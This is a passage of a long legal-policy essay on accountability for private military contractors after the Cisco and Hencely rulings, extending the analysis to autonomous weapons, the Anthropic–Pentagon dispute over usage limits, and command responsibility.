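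In *Sosa* (2004), the Supreme Court let judges recognize a few modern claims under the statute if the rule at stake was as definite and widely accepted as the ones lawmakers knew in the eighteenth century, and if allowing the lawsuit was prudent. The plaintiffs in Virginia relied on this test.

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, members of the Falun Gong religious movement said that the technology company Cisco had built surveillance tools that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. On June 23, 2026, six Supreme Court justices went beyond the question of whether Cisco had aided torture. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute at all, mainly because such suits interfere with foreign policy and the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. The majority left in place only claims for the three offenses that the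 English jurist William Blackstone had listed in 1769: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage, and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

Barrett also pointed out that Congress had already passed a law for torture victims, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. That law could not have helped the men from Abu Ghraib, because victims can use it only against individuals who torture under the authority of a foreign government, not against companies or people acting for the United States.

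The majority reasoned that ending these claims would not disrupt anyone's plans, because the Court itself had never created such a claim. But Barrett acknowledged in a footnote that many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements, some worth millions of dollars. Companies had settled partly because they might lose in court, and the ruling removed that risk.

In July, CACI (2026) asked the Fourth Circuit to throw out the verdict, arguing that under *Cisco* the trial court had never had jurisdiction. The plaintiffs answered that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, one of the three surviving offenses. They argued that the company, like pirates, had sought profit through cruelty, without any government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign state. The Fourth Circuit had called CACI a modern-day pirate in March, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights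 Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts.

On August 28, 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, added that piracy means robbery at sea, that the plaintiffs had never alleged it, and that the same argument would allow suits over any modern human rights violation.

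His reading of *Cisco* is hard to fault. The plaintiffs lost their verdict against CACI because the kind of claim on which they had won no longer existed. No court found that the jury had been wrong about what happened in the prison. Al-Ejaili said the most important part of the case was that an American jury had believed the plaintiffs.

### A wounded soldier sues Fluor

Two months before *Cisco*, the justices had made it easier to sue military contractors, in a case brought by U.S. Army Specialist Winston Hencely. On Veterans Day in 2016, Hencely, then 20, questioned a man walking toward a holiday footrace at Bagram Airfield, the largest American base in Afghanistan. The man, Ahmad Nayeb, detonated a suicide vest, killing five people, wounding 17 and leaving Hencely permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much worse attack.

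Nayeb had been in the Taliban. The military knew this but cleared him to work on the base under the "Afghan First" program, which required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. A subcontractor of Fluor, a large American company, employed him in a vehicle yard. According to the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Army's investigation found Fluor mainly responsible. Base rules required the company to escort Nayeb whenever he left his workplace, but it relied on a sign-out sheet that another Afghan employee kept. He walked around the base unnoticed for nearly an hour. He had also built the bomb with borrowed tools that he did not need for his job.

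Hencely could not sue the government because of its immunity, so he sued Fluor for negligence under the law of South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located. Fluor's defense grew out of *Boyle v. United Technologies*, the 1988 case that established the government contractor defense. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father blamed the manufacturer for an escape hatch that opened outward. The government's contract had required a hatch of that kind. The justices set three conditions under which a manufacturer can escape liability for such a design:

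- The government approved precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The manufacturer warned the government about dangers it knew of.

The defense protects a company from liability for the government's choices, since a company that had to pay for following them would charge more or refuse the work. The company can still be liable for its own choices. In the 1988 opinion's example, the government specifies only how much an air conditioner must cool, and the company that builds it can be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

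Lower courts had gone much further in war zones. Following *Saleh*, the Fourth Circuit adopted "battlefield preemption," a rule that federal law displaces state law in suits over a contractor's work in combat operations under military command. The rule barred these state-law suits even if the company had disobeyed the military. The trial judge and the Fourth Circuit both ruled against Hencely on this ground.

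On April 22, 2026, the justices rejected the rule 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or part of the Constitution supported it, and he drew on Garland's dissent in *Saleh*. A company is now protected if the government ordered or authorized the conduct in question. Otherwise, ordinary state law applies. The Army had required Fluor to employ Afghans, so Hencely could hardly win by blaming the company for that policy. But he says the Army never told Fluor to leave Nayeb unescorted and that Army rules required an escort.

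History also supported Thomas's position. In 1804, the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay for wrongly seizing a Danish ship, although he was following orders. In 2008, the Pentagon warned contractors not to expect the government's immunity to protect them from responsibility for their own actions.

### The dissent in *Hencely*

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives the conduct of war entirely to the federal government, so no state's injury law should apply to security on a base under attack. Kavanaugh had been on the panel that decided *Saleh*.

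Alito's practical objection is harder to answer than his constitutional one. Fluor has said it will blame the military, which cleared a former Taliban member to work at Bagram. Because the government cannot be a defendant, Fluor can blame a party absent from the trial, which lawyers call an "empty chair." A jury may then have to judge a commander's decision to accept some danger to win Afghan support. Officers may have to testify, and soldiers may question their own commanders. If the Army was partly at fault, Fluor might still have to pay all of Hencely's compensation.

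Thomas replied that the Fourth Circuit itself had found that Hencely's claims would not require judging whether military decisions were reasonable. Both justices can be right, because a plaintiff can prove that Fluor broke the escort rules without mentioning strategy, while Fluor can still raise strategy in its defense. Judges can limit what the jury hears about strategy but cannot exclude it entirely.

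The ruling supports the regulation view because outsourcing Nayeb's supervision gave Hencely someone to sue. If an Army sergeant had been in charge of Nayeb, the government's immunity would have blocked the suit. But the ruling only allowed his suit to continue. Almost ten years after the explosion, the justices sent the case back to the lower court, and Hencely still had to prove that Fluor's negligence caused his injuries.

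### Whether foreign victims can use the same rule

Nothing in *Hencely* limits the decision to Americans. Torture at Abu Ghraib broke the military's own rules, so a company could not easily claim that the government had authorized it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the decision also overrides the D.C. Circuit's approach, which had blocked the detainees' state-law claims in 2009.

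A foreign victim would still face obstacles that Hencely avoided. Many American courts apply the injury law of the place where the harm occurred. Alito lists cases that applied Iraqi or Afghan law to American contractors, and describes the Afghan civil code as barely addressing some basic questions. Both sides in *Hencely* relied on South Carolina law, so the choice of law did not decide the appeal. An Iraqi with no connection to any American state would have more trouble choosing a favorable law.

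Time is another obstacle. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the Abu Ghraib case "without prejudice," so the plaintiffs may file again, but the abuse happened in 2003 and deadlines for injury suits are usually a few years. The detainees in the D.C. case lost under a rule that the Supreme Court rejected 17 years later, and they probably cannot benefit from that decision. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, the plaintiffs in *Cisco* are now arguing that the Alien Tort Statute still lets federal courts hear their claims under state law. If they succeed, future victims may be able to sue in federal court.

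### The Montreux Document and the industry's code

Governments and companies also tried to prevent abuses without new treaties or lawsuits. On September 17, 2008, a year and a day after Nisour Square, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, Iraq and Afghanistan, endorsed the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the Red Cross had organized. The document restates what international law already requires of the states that hire private military companies, the states where the companies operate and the states where they are based. It adds more than 70 recommended practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it and making sure that someone has jurisdiction over its staff.

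The number of participating states later grew to more than 50, but Russia, the home of the Wagner Group, never joined. The document creates no new legal duties and no court or inspector to enforce existing ones. But a government that endorsed it can no longer plausibly say that contractors operate in a legal vacuum.

The companies made their own commitments in the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. When it opened for signature in November 2010, 58 companies signed, including Blackwater, by then renamed Xe Services. They promised to limit their use of force, vet and train their staff, and report abuses. By 2013, more than 700 companies had signed. That year, companies, governments and human rights groups founded an association in Geneva to oversee the code. Members have to pay dues and accept monitoring, and fewer than 150 companies joined at the start. This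 suggests that many companies had signed the code mainly to improve their reputations.

The association accepts complaints and can suspend or expel a member, but it cannot prosecute a guard, fine a company or order it to compensate a victim. It handles complaints largely in confidence, so outsiders have little evidence of how often it has punished a member for hurting someone. Expulsion hurts a company most when its customers care about membership. The US State Department has made membership a condition for its largest protective-security contracts, and Switzerland requires it of Swiss companies that provide security abroad. A company that works for a government or mining business with no such rule can ignore the code.

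Earlier experience in Iraq also suggests that whether companies follow voluntary rules depends on their customers. Gambone and McGarry describe an Army project to track every private convoy and security team by satellite, which many companies refused to join, citing business secrets. Contracts required background checks, but some companies would not pay for thorough ones. As a result, people whom American law barred from owning a gun at home, including former felons, carried military weapons in Iraq. Gambone and McGarry argue that companies later changed their practices because they wanted to keep their contracts. This supports Dickinson's proposal that governments write strict contracts, but gives little reason to trust a voluntary code on its own.

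### What reform achieved, and for whom

Supporters of regulation can point to gains. By 2011, an Iraqi court had convicted a foreign guard of murder, which Order 17 would have made difficult in 2007. Prosecutors persuaded an appeals court that MEJA could cover State Department guards in Iraq. Fluor cannot escape a lawsuit just by showing that it worked in a war zone.

Most of these gains came after a public scandal, and the courts took years to apply them. The first jury verdict against a contractor for Abu Ghraib came 21 years after the abuse and four years after the pardons for Nisour Square. People without lawyers willing to work on a case for that long have little chance. In the CACI case, lawyers from a nonprofit and private firms kept the suit going for 18 years.

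The government has also been an unreliable regulator. In *Hencely*, the Justice Department argued that contractors should be immune from suits arising from combat if they acted within the scope of their contracts, even though the Army had blamed Fluor for the deaths of its soldiers. This fits the Irregular Warfare Initiative's point that the governments responsible for tightening the rules also benefit from loose ones. A government that wants companies to accept dangerous work at a reasonable price has reason to protect them from lawsuits.

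By late 2026, the law offered more to an injured American soldier than to a tortured foreign detainee. The legal reasoning in the two rulings explains this better than Avant's possible explanation, that soldiers have constituents and foreigners do not, because judges decided both cases and Congress passed no law to help Hencely or stop the detainees. Thomas, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the majority in both cases, and both times the majority refused to let judges invent law that Congress had not written. In *Hencely*, the missing law was a defense for the contractor, so the refusal helped the soldier, who already had a claim under state law. In *Cisco*, it was a right to sue, so the refusal ended the detainees' case.

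Avant's explanation may matter more for what happens next, because Congress can change either result. It could give foreigners an explicit right to sue American contractors who torture them, which would answer Barrett's objection that only lawmakers can create one. It could also undo Hencely's victory. One option the Congressional Research Service lists is a law restoring contractors' protection from battlefield lawsuits, even for companies that broke their contracts.

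## Accountability gaps that autonomous weapons would inherit

The companies that build autonomous weapons are military contractors too, so the rulings in *Hencely* and *Cisco* apply to them as much as to a company that guards a base. Other problems with contractors would also carry over, and machines would make most of them worse but some easier to solve.

### Hundreds of people and no clear decision-maker

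At Nisour Square, prosecutors had to work out which of several guards fired which shots. A drone strike involves many more people, and many of them work for private companies. Contractors maintain and arm the aircraft and sometimes steer it during takeoff and landing, according to *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*. A day-long surveillance flight by the larger Global Hawk takes 300 to 500 people.

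The Air Force says that contractors neither fly the aircraft during an attack nor choose targets. But contractors who watch the same kind of video for years often understand it better than the soldiers they advise. Dickinson cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report suggesting that a contractor watching drone video essentially directed a Navy SEAL to a target. If a target identified this way turns out to be a farmer, the analyst can say he only described what he saw, and the officer can say he trusted an expert.

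Criminal courts convict individuals, so they have trouble with harm that many people cause together. Command responsibility requires a superior to have real control over the person who committed the crime, and an official who supervises a large contract usually has too little control over the company's employees. At Nuremberg, prosecutors tried to get around a similar problem by having six Nazi organizations declared criminal, so that membership alone would be enough for a conviction. The judges declared only three of them criminal and still required proof of each member's guilt.

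The philosopher David Luban, whom Dickinson quotes, argues that Nazi officials who did not know about the killings had usually taken care not to know. Dickinson is more worried about people who honestly do not know, such as a mechanic or programmer who works on one part of a weapon.

Dickinson's example is the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting weapon. If it killed a large number of civilians, a prosecutor could look at the person who was supposed to override it, the local commander, the officials who set the policy, the drafters of the targeting criteria, the engineers, or whoever supplied the intelligence. The American and British governments say the last person to make a decision about the weapon should be responsible. Under this rule, operators know in advance that they will have to answer for an attack, which is fair if they understand the weapon. But the rule could also blame a junior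 soldier for criteria that other people wrote. Dickinson thinks it is inadequate because no one person really makes the decision.

Autonomy could reduce the number of people involved on the day of an attack. *Contractors or Robots* (Calcara 2022) reports that some scholars expect fully autonomous aircraft to need no ground staff to analyze the battlefield. That would remove many of today's contractors, but other people would have shaped the decision to attack earlier, by choosing training images, setting limits and running tests. Some of them might not know they were working on a weapon, because much of the technology comes from civilian companies. An engineer who teaches software to recognize trucks for a delivery company could contribute to an air strike years later.

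A criminal court would find responsibility more divided with autonomous weapons than it was with contractors. A military inquiry might have an easier time, because software companies usually record who changed which line of code and when. Those records are better evidence than several guards' memories of a gunfight.

### Trade secrets and military secrets

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency, but not from a private company. Agencies can also withhold a company's confidential business information, as they often have with security contracts. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, information generally counts as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency no longer has to show that releasing it would seriously harm the company.

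With an autonomous weapon, the confidential information would include how the weapon selects targets. The company would treat its training data and test results as trade secrets. The military would also have good reason to classify them, because an enemy who knew how the software recognized a missile launcher could disguise one. A reform that dealt only with trade secrets would therefore reveal little.

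Military secrecy has already defeated lawsuits over an automated weapon. In 1987, an Iraqi missile killed 37 American sailors aboard the USS *Stark*. Some of the families sued General Dynamics and other companies, claiming that defects in the ship's Phalanx gun had contributed to the deaths. Federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of two of these suits, in 1991 and 1992, because a trial would have exposed state secrets. The plaintiffs were relatives of American sailors, and the Phalanx was much simpler than a weapon that relies on machine learning.

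Machines do have one advantage over guards, which is that investigators can replay a machine's decisions. No court could do this with the guards at Nisour Square. A drone can store its video, the location of each target and its software's recorded reason for attacking. Investigators can then run the same video through the same software to see whether the result is the same, and change one detail at a time to find what caused the mistake.

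Someone has to preserve those records and allow an outsider to see them. The government could require both in the purchase contract, as Dickinson proposes for other public values. Judges or inspectors with security clearances could then examine the records without publishing them. If the government requires neither, the company and the military will hold the best evidence of what went wrong, and both may have reason to withhold it.

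### Inspectors who need the supplier's help

Calcara writes that armed forces rely on contractors because they no longer have the skills to maintain and update their most complex weapons. Large defense companies are involved with a weapon from its design until its retirement, and they also turn the military's general needs into detailed purchasing plans. A company can therefore help define the standard by which the government later judges its work.

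The military typically hires contractors to test autonomous weapons, according to Dickinson, and some test their own products in the field. Northrop Grumman employees worked with the Navy on tests of the X-47B, an experimental unmanned aircraft. Good results often lead to a contract for upgrades, so a company that helps run a test may profit if the weapon passes.

The government had too few people to monitor guards in Iraq, but an official with no technical training could find out whether a company had done background checks or ask a witness whether a guard had fired at a car. Judging targeting software takes specialists, and civilian companies pay them more. In 2017, Amazon spent more on research and development than the global aerospace and defense industry, according to Calcara. Dependence on the supplier is therefore likely to be a bigger problem with autonomous weapons than it was with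 guards.

The Pentagon can still do some testing without the supplier. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the department approves new versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The department and outside cloud companies give the model tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The tests can show how often a model fails on the chosen tasks, but not why it fails or what it will do in a situation the testers did not foresee. The second limitation matters more for a weapon than for an office assistant, because an enemy will try to fool a weapon's target recognizer.

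### A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle

An invented case can show how American law would divide the blame. An American company sells the Army a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers. Its software scores every vehicle from 0 to 1, and the drone attacks any that scores above a set threshold. The drone hits a bus, killing six civilians and wounding an American soldier advising local troops nearby. Investigators conclude that the threshold was too low.

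Under *Hencely*, the company is protected if the government ordered or authorized the company's actions. For equipment, the company must meet the three *Boyle* conditions: the government approved the specifications, the equipment matched them, and the company warned the government of known dangers.

Suppose the Army chose a threshold of 0.8 because it wanted to miss as few launchers as possible. The company had warned that at this setting the software sometimes mistook buses for launchers, and it delivered what the Army ordered. The company meets all three conditions, and the Army decided to accept the risk.

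Now suppose the contract required a threshold of 0.95, and the company lowered it to 0.8 in an update, without telling the Army, so that the drone would find more launchers in a test. The product no longer matched the specification, so the company has no special protection and ordinary injury law applies.

Real contracts for this kind of software may fall between these two cases, because the government can specify results more easily than how the software reaches them. The Army might require the drone to recognize at least 95 percent of launchers and to misidentify no more than 5 percent of other vehicles. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, software that just meets this standard would flag 9 or 10 launchers and about 50 other vehicles. The company would have met the contract, but about five out of every six vehicles the drone attacked would not be launchers.

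The majority opinion in *Hencely* suggests that the company might still be liable. The Supreme Court repeated that a supplier generally has no special protection if the specifications did not address the defect, or if the government bought a stock model. This contract did not specify how the software should tell a bus from a launcher, so the drone resembles the air conditioner in the *Boyle* opinion. Makers of cheap, mass-produced drones could therefore have less protection than the maker of a custom-built helicopter.

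The company would answer that the Army had approved the error rate. It could also point to the review by senior officials that Directive 3000.09 requires, and argue that the government had accepted the weapon's design. Courts have not yet decided how the *Boyle* conditions apply to software that learns from examples.

The duty to warn is also weak because it covers only the dangers a company knows about, so the company may prefer not to test how its target recognition software classifies buses. An engineer can see the danger of a helicopter hatch in a drawing, but someone has to look for the dangers in a target recognizer. The government could solve this problem by listing the required tests in the contract.

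Congress could make contractors easier or harder to sue. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has protected companies involved in testing atomic weapons, and makers of autonomous weapons could ask for the same treatment. Congress could instead protect only contractors that followed specific government commands, not those that used their own discretion. That would leave many software companies open to lawsuits, since they make most of the detailed choices themselves.

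### Who could sue over the bus

The table gives the likely result for the company in each version of the case.

| What the company did | Wounded American soldier | Family of a bus passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the Army's precise design and gave warning | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| Departed from the design | Can sue under state law | Might be able to sue |
| Met a general standard or sold a stock model | Can probably sue | Might be able to sue |

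The soldier cannot sue the government, but he is entitled to military medical care and disability benefits. He can sue the company under the law of a state where it does business, as Hencely did. For him, the gap is about as large as with contractors, except that secrecy could be a greater obstacle. The families of the sailors on the *Stark* lost their case before any judge decided whether the gun had a defect.

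The bus passenger's family cannot sue the American government either, because the law that allows such suits excludes harm from combat and harm that occurs abroad. After *Cisco*, they also cannot use the Alien Tort Statute. They can still sue an American company in its home state under ordinary injury law, but the judge might apply the law of the country where the bus was hit. She might also decide that the case belongs in that country's courts, since American judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to an American's.

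One earlier case suggests how courts might treat lawsuits over autonomous weapons. In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked the plane, but the crew mistook it for a fighter, and the captain decided to fire. Relatives of some passengers sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that letting families sue the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

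*Hencely* probably weakens the second half of this reasoning for a company that departed from the Army's design, because harm occurring in combat is no longer enough to protect the company. But the government could still argue that the drone attacked vehicles, as the Army sent it to do, and that attacking the bus was a wartime mistake.

In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families of 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility, after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. Families can use that route only if their government is willing and able to bring a claim, and a government that relies on American military aid may not be. The U.S. military can offer condolence payments, but it doesn't have to.

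Foreign victims of autonomous weapons would find it harder to hold anyone accountable than victims of private guards did. Once Iraq could prosecute contractors, its police could arrest a guard who was still in Baghdad. The people who build an autonomous drone may never visit the country where it is used, and agreements between governments usually protect the soldier who launches it from local courts.

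### When a supplier refuses

Private contractors can refuse work that soldiers cannot. In April 2004, the logistics company KBR suspended some convoys in Iraq after insurgents attacked one carrying fuel and killed several drivers. When American maintenance companies left Afghanistan in 2021, much of the Afghan helicopter fleet was grounded. But companies that supplied guards, cooks and drivers were relatively easy to replace, because hundreds of firms did such work.

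A drone cannot quit as a human contractor can, but its maker can stop selling parts, withhold an update or set conditions on its use. Some suppliers can also cut off a service during a war. In 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX refused a Ukrainian request to extend its Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use sea drones against Russian warships. A private company had in effect blocked an attack, and few others could have supplied a substitute.

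### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute over whether a supplier may limit the use of its product reached American courts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

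In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract.

In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued instead that AI had changed what a government could do with information about its citizens, and that Congress had not written the existing laws with this in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

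Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk," or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

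Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth wrote that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

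### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerned the risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

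The evidence did not support this. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, although the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

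A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the defense secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

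The rulings differ partly because the judges viewed Anthropic's influence differently. The law firm Jones Walker reports that in April the appeals court had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, but it trains every model beforehand, including the replacements the Pentagon will want later.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it would let the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the president in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

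### Whether a company should be able to set limits

The government's best argument does not depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they are able to do. As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Even if the company meant this as a concession, a commander would have needed an executive's approval for that exception during a war.

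A supplier's veto over the use of force also raises a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. People who hold the lost-check view worry that contractors let governments avoid public consent, and a veto would give power to another unelected group.

Part of Anthropic's case is that the maker of a model knows better than its customer where the model fails, and the government usually wants suppliers to report such problems. The company also wrote that it had never objected to a particular military operation. At the appeal hearing, its lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the product if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). "All lawful uses" is broad, since American law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can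 waive its own review of them.

If suppliers cannot set limits, the government is more clearly responsible for how it uses the weapon. A supplier can still warn officials in writing, as *Boyle* encourages it to do, and leave the decision to them. But the warning would probably stay secret, and the victims could not sue the officials who ignored it. A contractual limit, by contrast, might prevent the harm.

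Anthropic would have had trouble enforcing its limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, because it could not see that use and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited one. It would have had to trust the Pentagon, much as the public has had to trust security companies that signed a voluntary code. If Congress wants these limits, it could write them into law and give an inspector the access to check compliance. That would also answer the objection that an unelected company was setting the limits.

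### Rules from Geneva

International rules have so far done little to control either contractors or autonomous weapons. Switzerland and the Red Cross began work on the Montreux Document in 2006 and finished it in under three years, partly because it was not binding on governments. But a United Nations working group began discussing a possible convention on private military companies in 2010, and more than a decade later there was still no treaty.

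On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

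A nonbinding text could still have some effect if large customers adopt it, as the State Department did with the security industry's code. The Pentagon could buy autonomous weapons only from companies that keep records of each attack and allow outside testing. But such a rule would give a government no reason to restrain itself, and governments choose where to send the weapons.

A binding treaty might not cover the manufacturers either. Robinson points out in *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* that the law of war mostly regulates states, not the private developers whose software affects battlefield decisions. The Montreux Document is a useful model because it divides responsibilities among the states involved. Drafters in Geneva could do the same for the state that uses a weapon, the state where its maker is based and the state where the weapon kills someone.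 The most useful rule for the bus passenger's family would require the maker's home country to let them sue in its courts.

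## Accountability gaps that autonomous weapons would create

Even if the bus passenger's family could sue in the manufacturer's home country, a court could only award them money, and nobody would stand trial for the deaths. Prosecutors took seven years to convict the guards from Nisour Square, but they always had suspects because people had fired the guns. When a machine chooses the target, prosecutors may find that nobody committed a crime.

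### Killing without a guilty mind

A crime normally consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, argues that a machine can perform the act without having the state of mind. An autonomous drone that shoots a surrendering soldier commits the same act as a war criminal, but without intent. International criminal courts generally try only human beings, and a machine cannot suffer from a punishment or learn from it.

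Prosecutors would then turn to the people behind the drone. An operator who deliberately uses it to kill civilians is as guilty as if he had used a rifle, and so is a programmer who designs it to kill them. Dickinson reports that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls these the "easy cases." In the hard case, everyone means to obey the law but the drone kills civilians. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), a commander who helped cause the deaths is guilty only if he acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness.

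A reckless commander knows that his attack may kill civilians unlawfully and goes ahead. A negligent one overlooks a danger that a careful officer would have noticed, and negligence is not usually a war crime. Recklessness is generally not enough at the International Criminal Court either, where prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

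### Why command responsibility breaks down

Command responsibility can make a superior guilty of crimes that other people committed, but Human Rights Watch finds an obstacle to proving each element of it when the weapon is autonomous.

To convict a commander for a subordinate's crime, a prosecutor must first prove that the subordinate committed one. If the subordinate is a drone that attacked a bus, then on a strict reading the case fails, because the drone had no guilty mind and so committed no crime.

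If the court let the case continue, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander knew, or had reason to know, what the drone would do. A commander has reason to know once he receives information alarming enough to justify an inquiry. Tribunals do not convict commanders merely for failing to look for such information. If his drones have never attacked a bus, he may have had no warning. He would have a warning if the drone reported each target and gave him time to stop the attack, but then he would be supervising it and it would not be fully autonomous.

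The prosecutor must also show that the commander failed to prevent the act or punish it. Nobody can punish a drone. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they act faster than people can, so a commander may have only seconds to prevent an attack, perhaps after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

The commander must also have had effective control, meaning a real ability to stop the subordinate, not just a higher rank. A commander loses that ability whenever the software malfunctions or the communications link fails.

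When a soldier murders a civilian, a court can convict the soldier even if his commander knew nothing. Human Rights Watch warns that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability-free period" before anyone raised an alarm, during which a weapon could repeatedly kill civilians without anyone being guilty of the killings.

The political scientist Heather Roff had reached the same conclusion a few years before. Her *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2011) imagines an American assault in 2034 in which several robots rewrite their own objectives and fire on civilians and friendly troops. She argues that a commander cannot know or control what such a learning machine will do. New America's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* (2015) quotes her making the point more briefly: "Suddenly everything becomes an accident."

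Courts could convict commanders anyway, under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Roff thinks this would ruin the doctrine, and her worry has some historical support. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted General Tomoyuki Yamashita of failing to stop his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, without direct evidence that he had ordered them or known of them. The United States hanged him in 1946. International tribunals have since rejected strict liability for commanders.

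Making negligent killing a war crime would be a milder change, but careless mistakes kill people in every war, with every kind of weapon. Prosecutors would have thousands of suspects and could pick the ones they disliked.

### The official answer

The American government holds that people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates one to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* applies the rules on attacks to people, not weapons. On this view, a drone is a weapon like a mortar, not a subordinate, so the obstacles to command responsibility do not matter. A court would only have to decide whether the person who used the drone broke the law.

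Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks command responsibility could still work. He would hold commanders liable for war crimes if they deployed a weapon whose targeting software had serious and foreseeable defects and took no reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

The official answer is stronger than Human Rights Watch allows, because people can predict roughly how many mistakes a machine will make even when they cannot predict any single one. For example, the drone could meet its contract while mistaking about 50 of 990 ordinary vehicles for launchers. A commander who has read the contract cannot know which vehicles the drone will wrongly attack, but he cannot plausibly say that he foresaw no wrongful attacks. A prosecutor could call this recklessness, and perhaps even knowledge of what would happen in the ordinary course of events. No court has yet decided such a case.

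The argument that a commander is criminally responsible for a drone's mistakes fails when those mistakes are very rare. If the drone misidentifies one vehicle in 100,000, the chance of a wrongful attack among 990 vehicles is about 1 percent. A careful commander could accept that risk, and if the drone then hit a bus, he would have done nothing criminal.

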